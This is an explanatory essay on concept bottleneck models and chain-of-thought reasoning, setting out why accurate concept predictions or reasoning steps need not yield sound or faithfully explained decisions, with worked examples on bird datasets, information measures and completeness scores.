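# Why accurate intermediate concepts and reasoning steps can still lead to wrong decisions

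## Models that state concepts or steps before they decide

Before giving a decision, some AI systems produce an intermediate result that a person can read. For example, a model that grades knee X-rays may first list the signs of arthritis it has detected. Research on such systems has centred on two designs. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) predicts named properties of its input, called concepts, and computes its decision from those predictions. One concept for a photograph of a bird might be "hooked beak". A language model that uses chain of thought writes out its reasoning, such as a calculation, before its final answer. A reader can check the intermediate result in both designs, but its accuracy alone does not show that the decision is sound or that the intermediate result explains it. Those conclusions need several further assumptions, and a model can predict its concepts accurately while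 violating any of them.

### The concept bottleneck model

The name comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which opens with a radiologist using a model that grades knee osteoarthritis. She may want to know whether the model found a bone spur, and whether its grade would change if she marked the spur as an image artefact. An ordinary neural network goes straight from pixels to grade, with no intermediate concepts for her to inspect or correct.

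Koh and colleagues split the model into a concept encoder, g, which turns the input x into one number per concept, and a decision head, f, which turns those numbers into the decision. The whole model is f(g(x)). The concept layer is a bottleneck because only information contained in the concept numbers can reach the decision head. A developer can build such a model from an existing network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty for differences between each unit's output and its concept's label. Training requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the right decision, but the finished model needs only the input.

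Researchers had already tried concept-like layers for faces and animals in 2009, but networks without them soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues later showed that a modern network with a bottleneck lost no accuracy on knee X-rays but lost some on birds. Research on CBMs has grown quickly since then. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers, including 2 from 2020 and 50 from 2025. It lists three advantages that draw people to CBMs: users can read the concepts as an explanation, correct a wrong concept to get a new decision, and work out whether an error arose in detecting the concepts or in reasoning from them.

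The bird photographs come from a dataset that most researchers call CUB, which provides much of the evidence about CBMs. Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected 11,788 photographs of 200 species from the image site Flickr. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, labelled each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. The labels are noisy because each came from a single worker with no special knowledge of birds, and one worker might call a belly red while another would call it reddish-brown.

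Koh and colleagues dealt with the noise by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wings", every crow photograph gets it. They then dropped attributes that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which reduced the 312 attributes to 112 concepts. In the processed data, two photographs of the same species therefore always have the same concept labels, even if a branch hides the wing in one of them. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) still describes CUB as the standard visual benchmark for CBMs.

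### Three ways of training it

Developers can train the encoder and the head separately, one after the other, or together, and this choice determines how the head learns to use concept scores.

In independent training, the head learns from the true concept labels while the encoder learns to predict them. The two are connected only when the model is used, so the head then receives the encoder's imperfect predictions instead of the true labels it was trained on.

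Sequential training fits the encoder first and then fits the head to the encoder's output, so the head can adapt to patterns in that output, including the encoder's mistakes.

In joint training, both parts learn at once. The procedure minimises

decision loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses),

where a loss is a number that grows with the size of the errors, and λ sets how much a concept error costs relative to a decision error. As λ approaches zero the concepts stop mattering and the model becomes an ordinary network with an oddly shaped layer. As λ grows very large the result approaches sequential training. For birds, Koh and colleagues settled on λ = 0.01, the value that gave the highest decision accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high.

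Their results on CUB were as follows.

| Training | What the head learns from | Wrong concept predictions | Wrong species decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept labels | 3.4% | 24.0% |
| Sequential | Output of a finished encoder | 3.4% | 24.3% |
| Joint | Output of an encoder that is still learning | 3.1% | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | – | – | 17.5% |

All three CBMs predict about 97% of concepts correctly, yet they misidentify the species in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases. Joint training comes closest to the ordinary network's accuracy because, according to Koh and colleagues, it lets the model modify its concepts to improve the decision. As a result, a jointly trained concept score may drift away from the meaning of its label.

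### Scores and interventions

A CBM's concept score is the encoder's estimate of the probability that a concept is present, such as 0.9 for "hooked beak". *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, distinguishes soft CBMs, which pass this score to the head unchanged, from hard CBMs, which pass only zeros and ones. The simplest way to make a CBM hard is to round the scores. Havasi and colleagues instead average the head's output over the possible concept values, weighted by their probability, so a score of 0.6 counts as a "yes" with weight 0.6 and as a "no" with weight 0.4. Soft models tend to decide more accurately, partly through leakage, which is information in the score that the true concept value does not contain.

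The displayed number can also differ from the number the head receives. In the sequential and joint bird models of Koh and colleagues, the head receives the logit, an unbounded number that a squashing function turns into a score between 0 and 1. Logits of 6 and 8 both appear as 1.00 to two decimals, but the head receives two different numbers. When Koh and colleagues gave the jointly trained head probabilities instead, its error on birds rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

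An intervention replaces a concept's predicted value with another to see how the decision changes. Havasi and colleagues illustrate it with a picture of a cat. The encoder gives "carnivore" 0.9, "claws" 0.8 and, wrongly, "two-legged" 0.9, and the head's output is Tyrannosaurus. When a person sets "two-legged" to 0, the output changes to cat without any retraining. In most experiments, a program simulates the person by filling in the true label.

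When the head receives logits, a 0 or a 1 has no direct equivalent, so Koh and colleagues used the 5th percentile of each concept's training-data logits for "absent" and the 95th for "present". On CUB they also changed related concepts together, because someone looking at a wing would report its colour once, not answer separate questions about red, black and brown.

An intervention changes a concept's score inside the model but nothing outside it. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve the predicted grade. A successful intervention is therefore evidence about how the head uses a score, but not evidence that the concept causes the disease.

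### The same promise in words

A chain of thought plays roughly the same role in a language model as the concept layer does in a CBM, but it consists of sentences rather than scores. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a series of intermediate reasoning steps in natural language that lead to the final output. In the paper's best-known example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The written steps are that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Given eight such worked examples before a new problem, the largest models wrote out their own steps and solved more than twice as many problems on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

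Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique and is now built into leading systems. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) report in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that three leading developers now offer flagship models that reason by default, and that users can no longer turn the reasoning off. Even when users can turn it off, models do not always stop writing out their reasoning. A group of 29 smaller open-weight models still gave long answers a third of the time when explicitly told not to show their working.

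Wei and colleagues also wrote that a chain of thought offers an "interpretable window" into the model's behaviour and a chance to find where the reasoning went wrong, but that a full account of the computations behind an answer remained an open question. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) still calls the causal influence of individual steps on the final answer poorly understood. A CBM in its basic form decides only from the concepts, whereas a language model still has access to the original question when it produces the answer, so its architecture doesn't force the answer to depend on the steps. Even if every step is correct, that doesn't establish that the chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reports what produced the decision.

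### Two birds with hooked beaks

A CBM might have to distinguish two equally common bird species that both have hooked beaks, using "hooked beak" as its only concept. It could correctly give that concept a high score on every photograph and still identify the species no better than chance.

Wah and colleagues point out that some bird species, such as certain sparrows, are almost indistinguishable even for expert birdwatchers. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) built a CBM to tell Le Conte's sparrow from the Savannah sparrow. It used six concepts, three pointing to each species, including "striped chest", "white throat" and "warm-colored eyebrow", and named the right species in 81.4% of test photographs. They then showed volunteers the model's output, including which concepts it had detected, and let one group change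 the concepts. Across this study and a second one on fraudulent emails, the concepts helped people decide more accurately only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify, and people actively used the option to change them.

Someone who looks at such a display will naturally infer that the model has recognised the beak, throat and chest correctly, so its choice of species is sound and the blue boxes are the reasons for it. The research literature encourages this inference. Knab and colleagues describe concept scores as explanations that show "not just what the model predicted, but why", provided that a person can interpret the head. Koh and colleagues treated low concept error as a sign that the model's concepts match the true ones, but concluded from their own experiments that concept accuracy and decision accuracy together do not determine how well interventions work.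 According to *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026), researchers still most often judge CBMs by those two measures alone.

The step from accurate concepts to a sound and explained decision rests on five assumptions:

1. **Average accuracy carries over to the case at hand.** Concept accuracy is an average over many concepts and many photographs. A model can score 97% and be wrong about the one marking that separates this A from a B.
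2. **The concepts suffice for the decision.** If A and B differ only in a marking that is missing from the list of concepts, no head can separate them from true concept values.
3. **A score means only its concept.** Suppose "hooked beak" comes out at 0.97 for every A and 0.93 for every B. Both values correctly indicate a hooked beak, and the gap between them gives away the species.
4. **The head reads only the scores.** In some models the head receives a concept embedding, a whole vector per concept, of which the user sees only a one-number summary.
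5. **The head applies the right rule.** If a striped chest marks species A and the model detects the stripes, a badly trained head may still answer B.

Violating these assumptions can harm either the decision or the explanation. The decision becomes less accurate when the concepts are insufficient or the head applies a wrong rule, even if every displayed concept is true. If a score carries information beyond its concept, or the head has another source of information, the decision may well become more accurate, but the displayed concepts no longer fully explain it. High decision accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the model based its decisions on the displayed concepts.

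Saralajew and colleagues make a related distinction between two ways a CBM can fail someone who inspects it. The head may rely on information that the concepts do not express. Or the head may use only the concept scores, but those scores may come from features that no person would count as evidence, as when a model infers "curved beak" from the general look of the species. If a person then examines the beak and corrects that score, the new score describes the beak, but the head has learned to use it as a clue to the species.

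### Counting information in bits

Two standard quantities make it possible to state precisely whether concepts contain enough information for the decision and whether a score contains more than it should. Both are based on entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero.

Take eight photographs, four of species A and four of species B, and draw one at random. Before anyone looks, the uncertainty about the species Y is one bit, written H(Y) = 1. The conditional entropy H(Y|C) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the value of a concept C is known. The mutual information I(Y;C) is the reduction:

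I(Y;C) = H(Y) − H(Y|C).

All eight birds have hooked beaks, so the conditional entropy given beak shape is still one bit and the mutual information is zero.

Now let C be "striped chest", and suppose that all four A birds and two of the four B birds have one. Two of the eight photographs show a plain chest, and those birds must be Bs, so no uncertainty remains. The other six show a striped chest, and four of those birds are As, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is (6/8 × 0.918) + (2/8 × 0) = 0.689 bits, so "striped chest" provides 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits of information about the species. A concept present in every A and absent from every B would provide the full bit.

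Havasi and colleagues use the same quantity to define when concepts suffice. They suffice when I(Y;X|C) = 0, where X is the photograph and C is the true values of all the concepts. This means that someone who knows every concept value would learn nothing more about the species from the photograph. If an expert could name the species of each of the eight birds from its photograph, I(Y;X|C) is one bit with "hooked beak" as the only concept, because that concept doesn't help distinguish A from B. Adding "striped chest" reduces it to 0.689 bits.

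Mutual information measures how much information a concept provides about the label in principle. Even if a concept provides a full bit, a head that has learned a bad rule can still predict the wrong bird every time.

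## What a concept accuracy figure shows and hides

Researchers usually support the claim that a CBM gets its concepts right with a single number, its concept accuracy. To compute it, they round every concept score to 0 or 1, compare the result with the label, and average over everything:

concept accuracy = number of predictions that match their labels / (N × K),

where N is the number of photographs and K the number of concepts. The usual CUB test set has 5,794 photographs, so with 112 concepts the figure averages 648,928 yes-or-no answers. Each answer counts the same, whichever concept it concerns and whichever photograph it belongs to.

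*Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) also reports the share of photographs on which the model gets every concept right.

### From single concepts to a whole photograph

A model that predicts 112 concepts per photograph with 95% accuracy makes an average of 5.6 errors per photograph. If the errors were independent, the chance that a photograph had none would be 0.95^112, or about 0.3%.

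Errors in real models cluster, so more photographs have no errors than if the errors were independent. At 95% concept accuracy, the share of photographs with a fully correct list can be anywhere from zero to 95%. If every photograph has five or six errors, none has a fully correct list. If the model gets all 112 concepts wrong on one photograph in twenty and makes no other errors, 95% of photographs have a fully correct list. In the results of Xu and colleagues, real models fall between these extremes.

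| Model and dataset | Concepts | Concept accuracy | All concepts right, if errors were independent | All concepts right, measured | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM, birds (CUB) | 112 | 96.4% | 1.6% | 36.4% | 75.9% |
| Energy-based CBM, birds (CUB) | 112 | 97.3% | 4.7% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Standard CBM, animals (AWA2) | 85 | 97.9% | 16% | 80.3% | 90.7% |
| Standard CBM, faces (CelebA) | 8 | 83.7% | 24% | 38.1% | 24.6% |

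On birds, the standard CBM makes about four errors per photograph on average. Since 36.4% of photographs have none, the others average more than six. The way CUB codes its concepts probably explains part of this clustering. CUB labels each colour separately, so a model that mistakes a black wing for a brown one makes two errors, missing "black wing" and wrongly predicting "brown wing". All photographs of a species also share the same labels, so a model that mistakes one species for another tends to get every concept on which they differ wrong.

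The energy-based model rates how well whole combinations of concepts and species fit together, instead of predicting each concept alone. Its concept accuracy is less than one percentage point higher than the standard CBM's, but it gets every concept right in nearly twice as many photographs. It makes errors in 28.7% of photographs, compared with almost two thirds for the standard model, though those photographs contain ten or eleven errors each, many more than the standard model makes in a typical photograph with errors.

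A model can also reach the right decision when some of its concepts are wrong. The standard CBM identifies the correct species in 75.9% of photographs but gets every concept right in only 36.4%. So in at least 39.5% of photographs, it identifies the correct species with at least one concept wrong.

Newer models have similar figures. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that its own model has 96.1% concept accuracy on CUB and identifies the species correctly 72.4% of the time. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the model has 85.0% concept accuracy but gets only 40.0% of decisions right.

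Concept accuracy rounds each score, so 0.51 and 0.99 both count as fully correct if the concept is present. In the same paper's results on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, its model and an energy-based CBM had almost the same concept accuracy, 86.5% and 85.8%. But the typical gap between the confidence of a concept prediction and how often such predictions were right was 1.0 percentage points for the paper's model and 10.9 for the energy-based one. Someone who takes a score of 0.9 to mean "right nine times in ten" could rely on the scores from the paper's model but not on those from the energy-based one.

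### Rare concepts and decisive ones

Most birds lack most attributes, so high concept accuracy is easier to reach than it looks. Koh and colleagues report that CUB has, on average, about one "present" label for every nine "absent" ones. For a concept at that ratio, a model that always answers "absent" is right 90% of the time. The rarest concepts they kept belong to ten of the 200 species, so always answering "absent" is right for about 95% of photographs. They gave the rare "present" labels extra weight in training to discourage this, but concept accuracy has no such correction.

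The same problem was worse for the knee X-rays. Radiologists had recorded 18 clinical signs besides the overall grade, and Koh and colleagues dropped eight of them, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays. These signs had too few positive examples to learn from, and including them made the predicted grades worse. If Koh and colleagues had kept cysts as a yes-or-no concept, a model that never detected one could have scored 95% or more on that concept.

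In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) therefore reject accuracy as a measure for rare concepts and use the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random photograph with the concept a higher score than a random photograph without it. A model that always answers "absent" has an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

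The choice of measure can reverse how two models rank. Saralajew and colleagues trained and tested several models on CUB's original labels, which differ from photograph to photograph. A standard CBM had higher concept accuracy than a model that works from small image patches (80.2% against 74.8%) but a lower AUC (0.64 against 0.70), meaning it was worse at telling photographs with a concept from photographs without it.

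An average can also hide an error that decides the outcome. Suppose two sparrow species have the same labels for 111 of 112 concepts and differ only in whether the breast is striped. A model that gets this concept wrong on every photograph of either species, and the other 111 right, has 99.1% concept accuracy on those photographs. With a faultless decision head, it names the wrong species every time. A model with 95% concept accuracy could name the right species every time if the head ignores the concepts it gets wrong.

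Even when accuracy is reported separately for each concept, it can hide errors that affect only a few species. Koh and colleagues measured it this way and found that their models predicted every concept well. But two sparrow species make up only 1% of the species in CUB. If a model is wrong about the striped breast on both of them and right on all other birds, its accuracy for that concept is still about 99%, and the average over all concepts falls by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. To find the error, one has to measure that concept on those two species.

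### What the labels record

All these calculations assume the labels are correct. On CUB, most researchers use the class-level labels that Koh and colleagues produced by majority vote. Saralajew and colleagues compared these with the per-image labels, which are the workers' original answers. The two agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs, so around 20 of the 112 labels on a typical photograph differ. Keeping only the roughly 55% of answers that workers were most certain about raises agreement to just 84%.

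The disagreements have several causes. A species may typically have grey legs, but a particular photograph may not show them. Males and females may look different, and the vote then records only the more common plumage. Workers also make mistakes. One marked features of the belly and tail on a photograph that shows only the head. In 64–65% of the disagreements, the worker saw a concept that the vote had marked absent, so hidden body parts can account for only about a third of the disagreements.

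Class-level labels also let a model reach 100% concept accuracy without examining any concept, because once it recognises the species, it can in effect look up that species' list. A model that reproduced the per-image labels exactly would score about 82%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score well above 82% only by predicting what is typical of the species, including features the photograph doesn't show. On this view, the roughly 95% that CBMs usually reach is a sign that they rely on species cues.

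That conclusion is probably too strong, because each per-image label comes from one untrained person. A vote over some 60 photographs of a species corrects many careless answers, so a model that detects visual features well could agree with the vote more often than a single worker does. One of their results suggests this. A concept embedding model (CEM), a type of CBM that represents each concept by a vector, learned from the per-image labels and matched 79.8% of them on test photographs. It matched 84.1% of the class-level labels, which it had never trained on. The 82% is therefore not a firm ceiling for detecting concepts from visual evidence. The lookup problem remains, though, because a model could score perfectly without visual evidence for any particular concept.

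Concept accuracy depends on which labels it is measured against. A CEM trained on class-level labels scored 94.9% against those labels but 81.2% against the per-image ones. The same model therefore makes about 6 errors per photograph by the first set and about 21 by the second. Neither set of labels is a perfect standard, since classifiers given the per-image labels instead of the photograph name only about 37% of species correctly.

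Koh and colleagues had mentioned in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still achieve high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set. Class-level labels skew CUB in this way.

### Whether a score depends on the part it names

A concept score is grounded if it responds to the evidence a person would use to judge that concept. For example, a grounded score for tail colour changes when the tail changes colour, but not when only the head does.

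Accurate prediction does not require grounding if concepts occur together often enough. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, give a bound for this. Suppose that s other concept values are clues to a bird's tail colour. Each clue occurs in at least a share β of photographs, and when it occurs, it indicates the right colour with probability at least 1 − α. Then a predictor that uses only the clues can keep its error rate to at most

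α + (1 − β)^s.

The α term covers misleading clues, and the other term covers photographs with no clue at all. With ten clues, each present in 30% of photographs and right 98% of the time, the bound is 0.02 + 0.7^10 ≈ 0.048. The predictor would get tail colour right about 95% of the time without using any pixels from the tail. The formula assumes the clues are independent, but a bird's features rarely are, so ten real clues may help less than the formula implies. CUB still offers many clues, because its 200 species have at most 200 combinations of the 112 concepts, and a model rarely has to distinguish two birds that differ only in the tail.

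Researchers first looked for grounding with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) made these maps for photographs where the models had predicted the concept correctly. For "wing pattern", the highlighted pixels covered the whole bird. For "leg color", none of the three methods they tried highlighted the leg. The results were the same with joint and independent training. An independently trained encoder receives no signal from the decision loss, so joint training cannot be the only cause.

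*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that, for a photograph of Le Conte's sparrow, one model produced much the same map for "brown upperparts", "striped breast" and "bill shorter than head", although these concepts concern different parts of the bird. The paper concludes that a model can make a prediction about a part without detecting it.

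Saliency maps are weak evidence on their own. These papers rely on a few pictures, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks. Changing the image and measuring the effect on the score is a more direct test.

Raman and colleagues did this first with artificial images containing up to eight shapes, each a triangle or a square. They chose the shapes independently, so a triangle on the left did not help predict the shape on the right. The models reached 100% concept accuracy. The researchers then searched for the changes to pixels outside one shape's position that would most affect that shape's score. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores moved by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest networks. Longer training improved concept accuracy but made this effect larger, and no training method they tried gave both perfect accuracy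 and a small effect.

The result proves that a model can have perfect concept accuracy while producing a score that depends on the wrong pixels. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the search can produce images unlike any a camera would record, and neural networks are generally vulnerable to such manipulation.

Raman and colleagues' test on CUB, a dataset of bird images, is closer to ordinary conditions. They blacked out the part of the bird that a concept refers to and measured the change in the concept's score, then did the same with an unrelated part. For a standard concept bottleneck model, the score changed by an average of 0.113 with the relevant part covered and 0.107 with the unrelated part covered. For a concept embedding model, the averages were 0.035 and 0.034. In one example, the model still predicted the tail colour with the tail covered, which they attribute to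 inference from the body or head.

The gap was larger on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons. Covering the relevant object changed the score by 0.144, while covering an unrelated one changed it by 0.095. COCO's labels record which objects are in each scene, whereas CUB's class-level labels are the same for every image of a species. This suggests that the labels affect grounding, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure.

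Saralajew and colleagues isolated the effect of the labels by training the same kind of model once on class-level labels and once on per-image labels. Their model computes each concept score from one patch of 33 × 33 pixels, so they could find the patch behind any score. They then measured how often the distance between that patch and the body part named in the concept was within 15% of the length of the diagonal of the box around the bird.

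| Part the concept names | Patch near the part, class-level training | Patch near the part, per-image training |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

The success rate for the head is 4.4 times that for the body under class-level training, and 1.3 times under per-image training. Saralajew and colleagues explain that the head is the best clue to a bird's species. With class-level labels, the species determines every concept, so the head becomes a good clue to all of them and the model uses it in place of the body, wing and tail.

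Per-image labels reduce the problem but do not remove it. Part of the fall in the ratio comes from worse results on the head, and the model still almost never locates tails and legs. In a stricter test, the researchers took pairs of concepts that share a description, such as "black wing" and "black tail", and checked whether the patch lay closer to the correct part than to the other one. It did 51.9% of the time with class-level training and 56.9% with per-image training, where chance is 50%.

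The test covers only one patch-based design and only concepts that the model predicted correctly. Other models seem to have the same weakness. Saralajew and colleagues cite a benchmark by Huang and colleagues in which most concepts of standard CBMs failed a similar test with eight underlying networks.

Someone choosing between the two patch-based models by concept accuracy would pick the one with worse grounding. The class-level model scores 90.4% against class-level labels, compared with 77.7% for the per-image model. It also scores higher against per-image labels, 80.0% to 74.8%, even though the per-image model was trained on them.

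A model can use the rest of the picture to predict a concept, just as a birdwatcher who recognises a species knows the colour of a tail she can't see. Raman and colleagues accept that such correlations can make concept predictions more accurate, but reply that the predictions then no longer reflect whether the concept is present, and that changes elsewhere in the image can disrupt them. It is also circular for a display to give "black tail" as a reason for the species if the model inferred the black tail from the species.

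### When another model supplies the labels

Human concept labels are expensive, so many recent CBMs learn from labels made by a vision-language model, a system trained on images and text. Debole and colleagues compared three of these designs and their own simple baseline with a standard CBM trained on human labels, giving every model the same list of concepts.

The machine-made labels varied widely in quality. Grounding DINO, the best labeller on birds, found 90% of the concepts that were present, and 97% of its "present" answers were right. The best labeller on celebrity faces scored 67% and 69% on the same measures. The figures for simple computer-drawn objects were only 30% and 32%, perhaps because these images look so unlike the photographs in the labeller's training data.

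Models trained on such labels could still make good decisions. The table compares the standard CBM with label-free CBM, which learns its concepts from CLIP. CLIP is a model that rates how well an image matches a phrase. The F1 score measures decision quality and has a maximum of 1.

| Dataset | Standard CBM: decision F1 | Standard CBM: concept AUC | Label-free CBM: decision F1 | Label-free CBM: concept AUC |
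|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn objects (Shapes3D) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.25 |

The two models decide almost equally well on birds, although their concept AUCs are 0.91 and 0.25. Several of the AUC values are below 0.5, which would usually mean worse than guessing, so it is safer to use them to compare models than to treat them as absolute measures. The gap is still large enough to show that a model's good decisions are poor evidence that its concepts are good.

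Debole and colleagues also measured aspects of concept quality that accuracy doesn't capture. Disentanglement is high when each learned concept carries information about only one true concept. Impurity is high when the learned concepts predict one another differently from the way the true ones do. They conclude in their abstract that concept accuracy and quality "are not strongly correlated", but their detailed results are more mixed. Across 75 trained models, concept AUC had a rank correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement and −0.76 with impurity, so models with more accurate concepts tended to do better on both measures.

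Leakage followed a different pattern. The researchers estimated it by comparing how well the predicted concepts and the true concepts predicted the decision, starting with the concepts least related to it. Any advantage for the predicted concepts counts as leakage, on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard CBM on drawn objects had a leakage of 0.18 despite its concept AUC of 0.99, whereas label-free CBM on birds had a leakage of 0.01 with an AUC of 0.25. Low leakage is not always a good sign, because a model that predicts the decision badly will tend to score low whatever its concepts contain, as Debole and colleagues point out.

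## When true concepts do not settle the decision

A model can get every concept right and still make wrong decisions if the concepts don't contain enough information to determine the answer. Suppose bird species A and B have identical true values for every concept on the list, and that of every 100 photographs, 60 show A and 40 show B. The head receives the same concept values for both species, so its best policy is always to answer A, which is wrong for all 40 photographs of B.

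More generally, the highest accuracy that any head can reach from true concept values is

Σ P(c) × max P(y|c),

where the sum runs over all combinations of concept values c, and the maximum picks the most common species y for each combination. For A and B there is only one combination, so the ceiling is 60%.

All the errors fall on species B. If A and B make up 1% of a larger collection and the concepts separate all the other species, the highest possible accuracy on the whole collection is 99.6%, even though the model never recognises B. A person who checks the concepts on a photograph of B will find that they are all correct.

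### Missing information and unavoidable uncertainty

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) calls a set of concepts complete when I(Y;X|C) is close to zero, a condition Havasi and colleagues also used. A set is incomplete when it leaves out information in the photograph that is relevant to the decision. For example, a model may be unable to recognise reptiles if "scales" is not among its concepts.

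Incompleteness is easy to confuse with H(Y|C), the uncertainty about the species that remains once the concepts are known. The two are related by

H(Y|C) = I(Y;X|C) + H(Y|X,C).

The last term is the uncertainty that remains even when both the photograph and the concept values are known, so no concept read from the photograph can remove it.

In the 60:40 example, H(Y|C) is 0.971 bits. Suppose A and B differ only in a wing bar that is not on the concept list. The more often the photographs show the wing, the more of this uncertainty comes from the missing concept.

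| Photographs that show the wing | Bits the concepts lack | Bits the photograph lacks | Best accuracy from concepts | Best accuracy from photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.971 | 0 | 60% | 100% |
| Half, equally for both species | 0.485 | 0.485 | 60% | 80% |
| None | 0 | 0.971 | 60% | 60% |

If no photograph shows the wing, the concepts are complete by this definition, even though the model is wrong 40% of the time. Adding "wing bar" to the list would help only in the other two cases.

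Completeness also depends on the true concept values, so a model that predicts some of them wrongly can still make the wrong decision. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which a model judges whether a filled-in Sudoku board is valid. Each of the 27 concepts records whether one row, column or block contains every digit once. A board is valid exactly when all 27 are true, so the set is complete. But a model with an independent 1% chance of getting each concept wrong would reject 1 − 0.99^27, or about 24%, of valid boards.

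### The completeness score

I(Y;X|C) is hard to estimate for real photographs. A common substitute is to compare the accuracy that concepts allow with the accuracy of an opaque network, meaning one with no concept layer. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this comparison into a score for concepts found inside a trained network:

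η = (sup_g P[y = argmax h(g(v(x)))] − a) / (P[y = argmax f(x)] − a).

The terms are as follows:

- f is the trained network, and f(x) gives its probability for each class. The denominator is therefore the network's accuracy minus a, the accuracy of random guessing.
- v(x) is the list of concept scores for input x. Each concept is a direction in the space of the network's internal activations, and its score measures how closely the activations point that way.
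- g tries to rebuild the activations from the concept scores alone. "sup" means the best possible g, which Yeh and colleagues approximated with a small neural network.
- h is the upper part of the original network, left unchanged, which turns activations into class probabilities.

The score is the share of the network's above-chance accuracy that the concept scores can recover. If the network is right 80% of the time, guessing is right 0.5% of the time, and predictions from the concept scores can be right up to 60% of the time, the score is 59.5/79.5, or about 0.75.

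The choice of baseline matters when some classes are more common than others. For the 60:40 birds, if an opaque network is always right, the score is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. The concepts provide no information about which bird is which, so the 0.2 comes entirely from knowing that A is more common.

A score for the whole set is necessary because counting concepts or testing them one at a time does not show whether the set is complete. Yeh and colleagues give an example with m independent yes-or-no concepts, each true half the time, where the answer is "yes" if an odd number of them are true. All m concepts together give a score of 1. If any one is missing, the rest predict the answer no better than chance, and the score falls to 0. Each concept also looks useless when tested alone.

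In Sudoku, by contrast, a developer can drop any single concept without losing information. If all nine rows and eight of the columns are valid, each digit appears nine times on the board and once in each of those eight columns, so the ninth column must be valid too. Whether a missing concept matters depends on what the others imply. To divide credit among concepts, Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages how much each concept adds to every subset of the others. In the odd-number example, each concept gets an equal share of 1/m.

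A high completeness score shows that the concept scores contain enough information to predict the class, but not that the named concepts do. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) gave a CBM random strings such as "yeoxs" as its concepts, and it still correctly classified more than 85% of the photographs in ImageNet100, which has 100 classes. An ordinary linear classifier on the same image features reached 91.3%, so the strings would get a completeness score of about 0.93.

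This happened because the model's encoder and head were both linear. Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one, so the model could work like the ordinary classifier, whatever names its middle layer had. When Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step to the encoder, meaningless concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points. The model still classified roughly 60% of photographs correctly with meaningless concepts, compared with 1% for guessing, so Tapli and colleagues go too far when they write that accuracy then faithfully reflects how relevant the concepts are.

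### Three properties called completeness

Researchers use "completeness" for three properties, and a set of concepts may have some of them but not others. The concepts may determine the true label, they may determine the model's output, or a few of the concepts may account for most of the output.

Whether the concepts determine the true label depends on the data, not on any trained model. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) explains how to adapt the score to measure this by removing the network from the formula and comparing the concepts directly with the labels.

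Whether the concepts determine the model's output is a question about the explanation. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) adapts the score by replacing the true label with the model's own answer. In the paper's example, finding out how an applicant's profession affects a model's loan decision doesn't require knowing whether the applicant later repaid.

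The original score mixes the two questions because it compares the accuracy of the reconstruction from concepts with the accuracy of the network. Suppose a network choosing between two classes and its reconstruction are each right on 80% of photographs, but are never wrong on the same photograph. The score is 1, although the two disagree on 40% of photographs.

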